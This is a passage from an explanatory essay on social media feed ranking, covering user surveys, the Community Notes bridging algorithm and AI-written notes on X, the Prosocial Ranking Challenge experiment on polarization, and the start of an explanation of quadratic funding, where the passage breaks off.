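Another survey at Facebook had the opposite effect. In 2020, when the New York Times published *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Facebook staff asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate a post bad if it had reached many people. The staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower. Harmful posts became less visible, but people also opened the app less often, according to Input's *Facebook could make a nicer News Feed but it would hurt revenue*.

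The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Someone whose videos match her interests has a reason to come back. She may also approve of a feed that is better for the world, but most of the benefit goes to other people, and she may miss the posts that used to make her angry. If companies keep only the surveys that improve retention, they will learn only about the judgments that bring users back.

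Retention is also an imperfect guide to what users want for themselves. It is a better guide than session length, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate act than watching one more video. But people also return out of habit, or because they fear missing out, like the students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear from their campus. A survey chosen for its effect on retention could favour posts that bring people back for these reasons.

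### What people say when asked

People may also give answers that make them look good. But participants in Milli and colleagues' study asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents, which few people would boast about, so they were not simply trying to look good.

In a small study by Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, participants aged 18 to 24 first spent a minute scrolling through eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged with reliable sources any more while scrolling. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post and then being shown many more.

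Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people and had each of them build a feed for one of three fictional users. These feeds used more trustworthy sources than a feed ranked by engagement, and mixed left and right about as well. This seems to contradict the Twitter audit, but the tasks were different. The interview participants chose for someone else, with an interviewer watching, from 15 posts that the researchers had balanced politically. They were probably showing what they thought a good feed should contain, whereas the Twitter users said what they wanted in their own. The interviews also cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers left out people who did not have one.

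Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets quite different answers from asking whether it would make other people angry. They also found that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with a scale on which four of the five options are favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

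*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that people often know what they prefer without knowing why, so replacing data on their behaviour with their explanations would not solve the problem. The paper recommends adding self-reports to the behavioural data instead. This seems right, though the argument is a stronger objection to asking people to describe their ideal feed than to asking whether they were glad to have watched a particular video, because the second question needs much less self-knowledge.

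Viewers can also be fully satisfied with a video that is false. YouTube concedes that they may give high ratings to videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so its system lets assessments by trained human evaluators override the surveys on news and science. Repeated surveys can't replace those assessments, because a viewer may continue to endorse her choice to watch such a video.

### Buttons, brigades and copied posts

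Platforms could collect more judgments by giving everyone a button, but on most platforms at most a few per cent of users touch the ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Rare answers can still be useful. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post, and used it to predict what people would dislike. In a test, users rated posts 3.3 per cent higher on the "worth your time" survey, and inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10 per cent less common.

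People press buttons more readily when doing so lets them express something. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig and colleagues (2023) added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated site showing 100 news posts, half of them false. Participants pressed these buttons more often than "like" and "dislike", and used them to distinguish true posts from false ones more accurately.

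Other participants then chose which posts to share. Those who saw how many trust or distrust reactions each post had received shared true posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than false ones. The gap was about 8 points for people who saw likes or dislikes and for people who saw no feedback. People shared roughly the same number of posts under all three conditions.

A trust button influences the people who share posts, so it could improve a feed even if the ranking algorithm ignored it. It measures whether people believe a post, not whether they are glad to have seen it. It would also be an obvious target for manipulation on a real platform. The participants had no campaign to promote or audience to win, and the counts they saw came from an earlier experiment, although they thought the reactions were live. Researchers have found Twitter users reporting posts to advance their own accounts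 or causes. Some platforms limit how much any one user's reports count, or give users private reliability scores.

Random surveys are harder to manipulate in this way, because a group of activists cannot arrange to be asked. Publishers can still game the model that predicts survey answers. In 2019, Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running many of the most popular American pages for Christian, Black and Native American users. They mostly copied posts that had already attracted high engagement. If feeds ranked posts by predicted survey answers, the same people could copy posts with high predicted scores instead. Adding an inspirational caption might raise a post's score without making it more valuable. New surveys would eventually reveal the problem, but only after enough people had seen the posts and said they were not worth their time.

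The company can also choose a survey question to get the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Users would still answer honestly, but the company would already know which posts their answers would push down.

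## Community Notes and agreement across opposing groups

Milli and colleagues found on Twitter that a feed ranked by a user's own answers can please her and still be full of attacks on people she disagrees with. Community Notes, which X uses to add corrections and context to posts, instead requires approval from people who usually disagree. Contributors write notes about posts that may mislead, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors with different viewpoints find it helpful.

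Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. The programme's builders recall in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that many people did not want a technology company deciding what was misleading. People who thought a label was biased were unlikely to learn much from it, even if it was correct.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm. It predicts each rating from four quantities:

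predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The overall mean reflects how favourably contributors rate notes in general, and leniency is how much more generous a particular rater is than the average contributor. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so the last term raises the prediction when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

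The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings together. It estimates raters' viewpoints from their rating histories alone and uses no data about their politics. Meta, which has a similar system, gives the example of Alex and Harshita, who both find the same five notes about football helpful, and Maria, who finds none of them helpful. If all three find a sixth note helpful, Maria's rating is the most informative.

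Suppose that four equally lenient people rate two notes, and that the overall mean is 0.3:

| Rater | Viewpoint | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Ben | −1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Carl | −1 | Not helpful | Helpful |
| Dora | +1 | Helpful | Not helpful |

Both notes have three approvals out of four, so a simple vote would treat them alike. The formula fits note B's ratings, which are 1 from Ann, Ben and Carl and 0 from Dora, if the note has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the note's popularity, which leaves little for helpfulness.

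The best fit for note A is a helpfulness of 0.53 and a viewpoint of 0.17. In this example, helpfulness depends on the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, so Ann, Ben and Carl cannot outvote Dora.

Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note at a helpfulness of 0.40. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's core model still uses that threshold and also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A would pass both tests and note B would fail both.

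In practice, four ratings are too few. The program pulls scores towards zero to avoid relying on too little evidence, and Laprevotte calculates that this is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. Note A's score would fall below 0.2. With the same overall mean, a note would need 12 ratings even if they came equally from both sides and every rater found it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum on X at about 10.

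Even a "helpful" rating can hurt a note. If the formula already predicts 0.7 from a lenient rater before accounting for the note's helpfulness, her "helpful" adds only 0.3, less than the 0.40 the note must average. Her rating can therefore push a note that has only just qualified back below the threshold.

### From notes to other content

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) credits Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn with generalising this idea in 2023 as *bridging-based ranking*. The term covers ranking that favours items approved of by people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does, and ranking that favours items likely to improve relations between those people. An item can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Both sides may enjoy the same joke without thinking any better of each other, and a courteous argument for one side's view might improve relations without winning everyone's approval.

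In June 2025, X began a small test of the first kind of ranking on ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) describes how X asked selected contributors about posts that had attracted some early likes, including whether a post was funny or helped unify people on a polarizing subject. X wanted to develop an open-source algorithm to find posts that people with different perspectives like. According to Social Media Today, the ratings did not affect how many people saw a post, so the pilot could not show how such a ranking would affect users. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has used randomized trials to test bridging in whole feeds.

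### Accurate, effective and late

The notes that X displays are usually accurate, at least on the subject researchers have checked most carefully. Miller and colleagues report that medical professionals judged 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, but outside teams did the research they cite on accuracy and spread. One team found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Another estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly double the odds that authors delete them. Neither team could assign notes at random, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

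These effects begin only when a note appears, which Laprevotte reports is on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte also cites research showing that about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note appears. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46 per cent cut in the remaining 20 per cent would remove only about 9 per cent of all reposts. This would help explain why the introduction of Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

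Part of the delay comes before anyone writes a note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 posts and found that contributors wrote the note a median of 9.7 hours after the post. The first reply correcting the post typically came within about six minutes. X could use those replies to alert contributors sooner.

X displayed 91,670, or 11 per cent, of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the others were probably poor or unnecessary, but some went undisplayed because people stopped rating them. Laprevotte re-estimated the core model and found 529,847 notes that passed every test except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would have reached it if they had kept receiving equally good ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent received no further ratings from qualified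 contributors after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once the evidence from its raters is stronger, on eight measures, than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already displayed. The measures include support and opposition from each side. On the same data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39 per cent. Notes that X also displayed would have appeared sooner under the rule, by a median of 0.9 hours. Laprevotte judged the notes' quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86 per cent of these ratings were favourable for the added notes, compared with 91 per cent for the notes X displayed. X could therefore show many more notes with a modest loss of quality, but the rule would do little to shorten the day-long delay.

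Users do not seem to learn much from being corrected. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts had received displayed notes with users whose posts had received only proposed ones, and found that the first group did not go on to post detectably less misleading material.

### Notes written by AI

X has tried to increase the number of notes by letting AI systems write them. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect their own note-writing programs, but human contributors still decide which notes X displays. By September 2026, X was displaying 86 per cent more notes a day than before the change.

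Most of the AI notes come from X's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed, while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. It collects posts that users have asked contributors to check, or have questioned in replies to X's chatbot, Grok. A model then predicts which of them could receive a note that raters would approve.
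2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. X's engineers trained one of them on data about which notes people had previously found helpful.
3. Other models discard drafts that are badly sourced or that raters would probably reject.
4. Once a note is up for rating, the program checks the votes every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

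X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit, and raises the limit for writers with higher scores. A writer's score is the number of its notes displayed minus the number raters judged unhelpful, as a share of its recent notes. A writer with a score of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500.

Using a model to screen notes before raters see them saves volunteers a lot of time, but it rewards writers for choosing claims that people will agree on. A correct note about a divisive rumour may never reach raters because the model predicts they will reject it. Platforms that rank feeds by predicted survey answers face a similar problem, since errors in the model can go unnoticed if nobody sees the items it screens out.

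Among posts with displayed notes, 42 per cent had notes only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but some people may have stopped looking for posts to correct because the AI had usually written a note first. An outside evaluation that they cite is more reassuring about quality. It found that one independent AI writer's notes did better than the human average after the researchers adjusted for how many people had seen the notes.

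Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several voting cycles, built her own AI writer. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), she reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer has the same public interface and limits as everyone else's programs, and that its code is open. Even so, X began the programme because people did not trust it to correct posts, and it now writes most of the corrections they see. Human raters can still refuse a note, but X's models increasingly determine which claims reach them.

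The system therefore depends on whether people keep rating. Nearly a million people had written or rated at least one note by the end of 2024, and the data Laprevotte used in 2026 cover about 1.5 million raters. Both totals are cumulative, so they would keep growing even if the number of active contributors fell. Low publication rates could discourage people, since writers are far more likely to contribute again if X displays their first note.

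### Meta's version

Meta ended its American fact-checking partnerships in 2025 and introduced its own notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. YouTube and TikTok have tested similar features. Meta combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus into a single score, as it explains in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). Unlike X, Meta has not made its algorithm public.

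In September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It said that its 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States had seen one in July. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is only 0.036 notes per contributor. Audience figures also leave out the false posts that never received a note. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered just 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

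### Considered judgment or easy agreement

Agreement between opposing groups seems to be evidence of considered judgment. Contributors tend to flag and rate posts they disagree with, so someone who approves a correction to her own side is acting against a known bias. She also sees a note and its source, which encourages more thought than a post with a "like" button. But she is judging whether the note is helpful, so her rating does not show whether she, or anyone else, was glad to have seen the post.

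People also agree when they have nothing at stake. A note explaining that a storm photograph is ten years old could pass easily because neither side has a reason to object. No one can tell from the score alone whether people agreed for this reason or against their inclinations.

Divisive claims with clear evidence against them are a better test, and Community Notes often fails it. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, an influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating the results, and people claimed that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. DiResta reports that both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed. Before the midterm elections that November, the ratings company NewsGuard examined false election claims on X and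 found that 93.1 per cent had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

A high score is therefore good evidence that a note is useful, but a low score is only weak evidence that it isn't. Because readers see only the high-scoring notes, some may assume that a post without a note has survived scrutiny, when it may have a note that isn't shown because two groups disagree about it.

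X could lower its threshold for such claims but would risk losing readers who trust the notes because their own side helped approve them. It would probably do better to keep the threshold and show professional fact-checks separately. Notes on common false claims often build on those fact-checks, and DiResta's program relies on journalists and fact-checkers because many official websites block bots. When Meta ended its partnerships with fact-checkers, it cut support for work that its volunteers may need.

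The algorithm can also miss a disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* notes that X gives each person a single viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting". That number reflects the divide that explains most ratings. If a dispute splits people along a different line, such as between two religious minorities, a note that offends one of them may still appear to have support from opposing groups.

### Coordinated rating

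Requiring both sides to agree makes it hard for a group to get a bad note approved, but easier for it to block a good one. In Laprevotte's tests of X's system, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0 per cent. The proposed rule based on earlier notes would reduce suppression to 5.6 per cent but raise promotion to 17.7 per cent.

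People have already tried to suppress notes. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had spoken in code about taking methamphetamine, and in March 2025 it asked its Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on that post.

More patient manipulators can pretend to be on the other side. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group could have some of its accounts vote like its opponents for a while, then use them to approve its own notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies coordinated manipulation of the core formula and lists some of X's further defences. X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, and it waits for more ratings before displaying a note that has provisionally passed. This wait adds to the delay that already limits what notes can do.

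### Who bears the cost

Community Notes contributors are unpaid volunteers. Their ratings affect how visible a note is, whereas in quadratic funding the breadth of a project's support affects how much money it receives. DiResta would have to pay X for her program to read posts there, and she describes running it as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". If false posts bring in money or followers before a note appears, the people who post them have little reason to stop.

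## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes attaches corrections to individual posts and leaves the rest of the feed alone. In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, announced *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), a competition to redesign the feed itself. The organisers offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms and promised to test up to five of them on Facebook, Reddit and X. The tests would use a browser extension, so they did not need the companies' help.

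*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 American adults. The researchers use "prosocial" for posts that are informative, constructive, supportive of democracy or likely to bridge divides. They randomly assigned participants to one of five new algorithms or to a control group that kept each platform's own ranking. For those assigned a new algorithm, the researchers' extension altered their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election and inauguration.

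When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, which returned a revised feed. Advertisements stayed where they were. The server took half a second to return every feed, including the unaltered ones, so that differences in loading time would not distort the comparison.

### Five alternative feeds

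Two of the algorithms used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments. Its developers had trained the relevant version on about 12,000 comments that people had rated for qualities such as compassion and insult. *Uprank Bridging* averaged a post's scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and put the highest averages first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted penalties:

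score = bridging − ½ × manipulative persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Persuasion here includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a heartfelt but furious post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, while a duller post scores 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the other two. The first algorithm ranks the furious post higher, but the second gives it 0.3 and ranks it below the duller one.

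The other three algorithms came from the competition, and all of them brought in posts from elsewhere:

- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters should like. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each candidate post, which needed at least a 3 from both.
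- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 outlets that two rating companies consider reliable. It drew a quarter of them from the left, a quarter from the right and half from the middle, and matched them to topics the user already saw.

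Diverse Approval follows the same principle as Community Notes, but uses a language model's predictions instead of people's votes. None of the five algorithms used participants' own judgments of the posts, so the quality of the models matters a great deal. The researchers dropped a Perspective score for "nuance" after finding that it mostly measured how long a comment was, but they did not systematically validate the model that predicted what Republicans and Democrats would like.

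### A small fall in hostility

The main outcome was *affective polarization*, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Participants rated each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. They answered when they signed up, and the researchers invited them to answer again just before the election and just before the inauguration.

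The table shows the main results. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Algorithm | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
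| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" individually reduced polarization significantly. The estimated effects of the other algorithms were in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to show which algorithm worked best.

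Across all five algorithms, the thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, though this result alone is significant only at the 10 per cent level. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the algorithms reversed two and a half years of it. But the gap averaged about 40 degrees, so it shrank by less than 4 per cent. About half of the change in the wider index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which most people would not consider reconciliation.

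Participants became slightly more trusting of people in general. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants also didn't get better at telling real headlines from altered ones, even with Add News, which its designers built partly to improve knowledge of public affairs.

Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit. Relative to these averages, the pooled results show that time spent fell by 7 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Reddit, and rose by 11 per cent on X. Total time on the three sites fell by about 2 per cent, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

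The pooled figures for time are less representative than they look. They are almost identical to the combined figures for the two Perspective algorithms, probably because the statistical model matched control users to those algorithms' start date. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X and losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit.

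Nobody knows why X differed. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had made its feed so infuriating that the alternatives were a relief, while Facebook and Reddit had not yet gone that far. Diverse Approval does not fit this explanation well, since it reduced time on X by half a minute.

### Whether the effect is real

With about ten main outcomes, one or two could easily look significant by chance. The fall in polarization would no longer be significant under the strictest usual correction for this, so the case for it depends partly on other experiments.

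The most similar study is *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), which *Science* published in revised form in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed an extension that changed their X feeds for a week. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent, and added more flagged posts to other participants' feeds.

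People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. This symmetry makes it less likely that the results are due to chance. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but not when asked afterwards about the whole week. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello points out that the warmer feelings might fade or build up over time. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that some effect lasts for months.

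The two thermometer results are not quite comparable, although Stray and colleagues set them side by side. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards opponents. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides, so their 1.5 degrees includes people's cooler feelings towards their own party.

The main evidence against feed changes affecting polarization comes from Meta's experiments during the 2020 election. Working with outside academics, the company gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes affected polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023 increased engagement and shifted their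 opinions towards more conservative positions. According to Stray and colleagues, the switch did not change affective polarization either.

The most likely explanation is that these experiments changed where posts came from or when they appeared, while the later ones selected posts by their content. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* makes this argument, and it fits Piccardi and colleagues' results well. But an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is small enough for a single study to miss, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

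### Nine minutes a day

The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, and most people use social media on their phones. It recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of use a day on the three sites, but just over half of the participants said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media. They probably spent most of that time looking at ordinary feeds.

Recruitment was also difficult. The researchers screened more than 250,000 people, of whom about 17,000 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, against a planned maximum of about 12,000. Many people seem to have been confused about when they would be paid. The extension changed nothing for at least the first 14 days, so those who left in the first week cannot have been reacting to a new algorithm. Once the changes began, people with altered feeds were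 no less likely to answer the surveys than the control group. The comparison between groups therefore seems fair, but the participants were unusual. They were desktop users who would let researchers track their browsing for a few dollars, and 62 per cent of them were Democrats or leaned that way.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. The algorithm would reach phones, less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These effects are plausible. But publishers could also game the classifier, as they could a model that predicts survey answers, perhaps by adding a touching personal story to an attack. During the experiment, nobody outside the team knew which posts the extension favoured. If the algorithm had kept the "nuance" score, writing longer posts would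 have helped publishers rank higher.

### Better for society, worse for the user

Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This change was larger than the fall in polarization, and the evidence for it is stronger because it would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple outcomes. The measure combines four questions about each site: whether, in the past two weeks, participants had made a meaningful connection there, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something, or seen content that was bad for the world.

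Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Add News produced the largest falls in both polarization and user experience. News is often upsetting, and the stories came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The project's organisers also admit that they never had users try the algorithms and suggest improvements before the experiment.

A feed can therefore be better for society while its users like it less. Milli and colleagues found the opposite problem on Twitter, where feeds built from users' stated preferences still contained many attacks on the other side. Feed designers have to decide whether to aim for benefit to society or user satisfaction, because an algorithm that achieves one may not achieve the other.

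Users who report a worse experience may still want to keep the feed. A person may be glad, on reflection, to have read about a war that upset her. The researchers could have tested this at the end of the study by telling participants what their algorithm had been doing and asking whether they wanted to keep it. The four survey questions did not measure this, but they come closer to a considered preference than time spent does. Challenging Stereotypes increased time on X while making people's reported experience worse.

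A laboratory experiment shows why asking people how much they like a feed is not enough either. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes how 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics, and 1,000 others then saw feeds of three posts. Those who saw posts that had been popular with people who shared their politics rated them as more insightful, but ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than people who saw any of the other four kinds of feed, including a random one. Some of them might have rated the posts lower if they had known this.

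In the same experiment, posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of brought the two groups' beliefs closer together on some topics but not others. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes this as only partial support for bridging.

The interests of users and society do not have to conflict. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers randomly gave people a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or one that demoted toxic posts and posts by people who post unusually often. After the 2024 election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage and political content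 than the chronological one. People with the third feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic similarly reduced polarization without a significant decline in user experience. Both algorithms mainly demoted hostile posts, whereas Add News and Challenging Stereotypes showed people unfamiliar ones. Designers who want users to accept a less divisive feed would probably do better to start by demoting hostile posts, although Bluesky's users lean left and may be easier than X's users to please with less outrage.

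### Who would pay for it

Donors and Google Jigsaw paid for the Challenge, and recruiting participants alone cost more than $400,000. A platform that adopted one of the algorithms would have to cover any lost advertising revenue. X might gain from Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, but Facebook would lose about 7 per cent of the time its users spend on the platform on computers. In the first version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent on X, reposts or likes. People with cleaner feeds liked 4.2 per cent of posts, compared with 5.0 per cent in the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

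Users have little reason to make up the difference, because if one person becomes less hostile, most of the benefit goes to the people she would otherwise have been hostile to. Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, which will let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. It should at least show whether people keep such a feed once they know what it does.

*Community by Design* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Prosocial Media*, proposes charging groups instead. It starts from the idea that people belong to many overlapping communities. A community may be a group people have formally joined or simply a set of people with similar attitudes (Tech Policy Press, *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?*).

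If a church has liberal and conservative members, a post that both groups approve of is *bridging* for the church, in Weyl and colleagues' terms, and a selection of posts that represents each group fairly is *balancing*. The platform would label posts accordingly, so members could see which of their communities a post appeals to. The church could pay a subscription to have such posts rank higher in its members' feeds. If the church agreed, advertisers could also reach its members, either by paying the church or by funding a higher ranking for the posts it values.

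This is a more sensible way to assign the cost. A church close to splitting has a reason to pay for its members to get along, and it can collect the money from all of them, much as the students in the TikTok experiment wanted a limit that applied to everyone. The price need not be high. If a platform earned $100 a year from each member and lost 7 per cent of it, the church would have to pay $7 a year per member to cover the loss.

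It is hard to tell what the $7 has bought. With 9,386 participants, Stray and colleagues could measure the change in polarization to within about 0.024 standard deviations, which was barely precise enough to detect it. A community of 1,000 people running the same experiment could measure it only to within about 0.07, more than twice the size of the effect. So the church could pay only for posts that carried the right label, not for less hostility among its members. Publishers would then have an incentive to earn the label in the cheapest way possible.

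The closest thing to a test of these labels so far is not encouraging. Diverse Approval, which promoted posts that should have appealed to both parties, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization of all five algorithms. The test was imperfect because it used a language model to estimate what would appeal to two enormous groups, and a church's own members might be better judges of what brings them together. The posts that significantly reduced polarization were conventional news stories and posts without much outrage, both of which can be identified without a community's approval.

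Money could also make relations between communities worse. The quickest way to unite a divided group is often to attack another one, so a post that both wings of the Republican Party love may be an attack on Democrats. It would still count as bridging for the party that paid to promote it. Weyl and colleagues answer that people belong to overlapping communities, so a Republican's church or workplace may be paying to promote something else. How well that works depends on whether groups that include both sides can outbid those that don't.

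## Gitcoin and quadratic funding

A church can ask its members to share the cost of a calmer feed, but collecting money from everyone who relies on a free piece of software is much harder, since many of them don't know it exists. Economists call such software a *public good*, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose 100 people would each gain two cents from every extra dollar spent on it. The dollar would be worth $2 to them as a group, but none would give up a dollar to gain two cents. They could vote on whether to fund the software together, but a majority vote gives someone who barely cares the same say as someone who depends on it.

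Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed *quadratic funding*, a rule for sharing out matching money that favours projects with many small contributors over those with a few large ones. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and Glen Weyl later worked on the proposal that would let a church pay for its members' feeds. Under their rule, a sponsor tops up the donations until each project has the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

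funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + …)²

The same $100 in donations can therefore bring in very different amounts:

| Donors | Each gives | Project receives | Sponsor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 10 | $10 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 100 | $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

### Why the square root

Call the sum of the square roots *S*, so that the project receives *S*². If a donor who has given *c* adds a little more, calculus shows that funding rises by *S*/√*c* for each extra dollar. For one of the 100 people who gave $1, that is $100. She will keep giving until her last dollar brings her exactly a dollar's worth of benefit:

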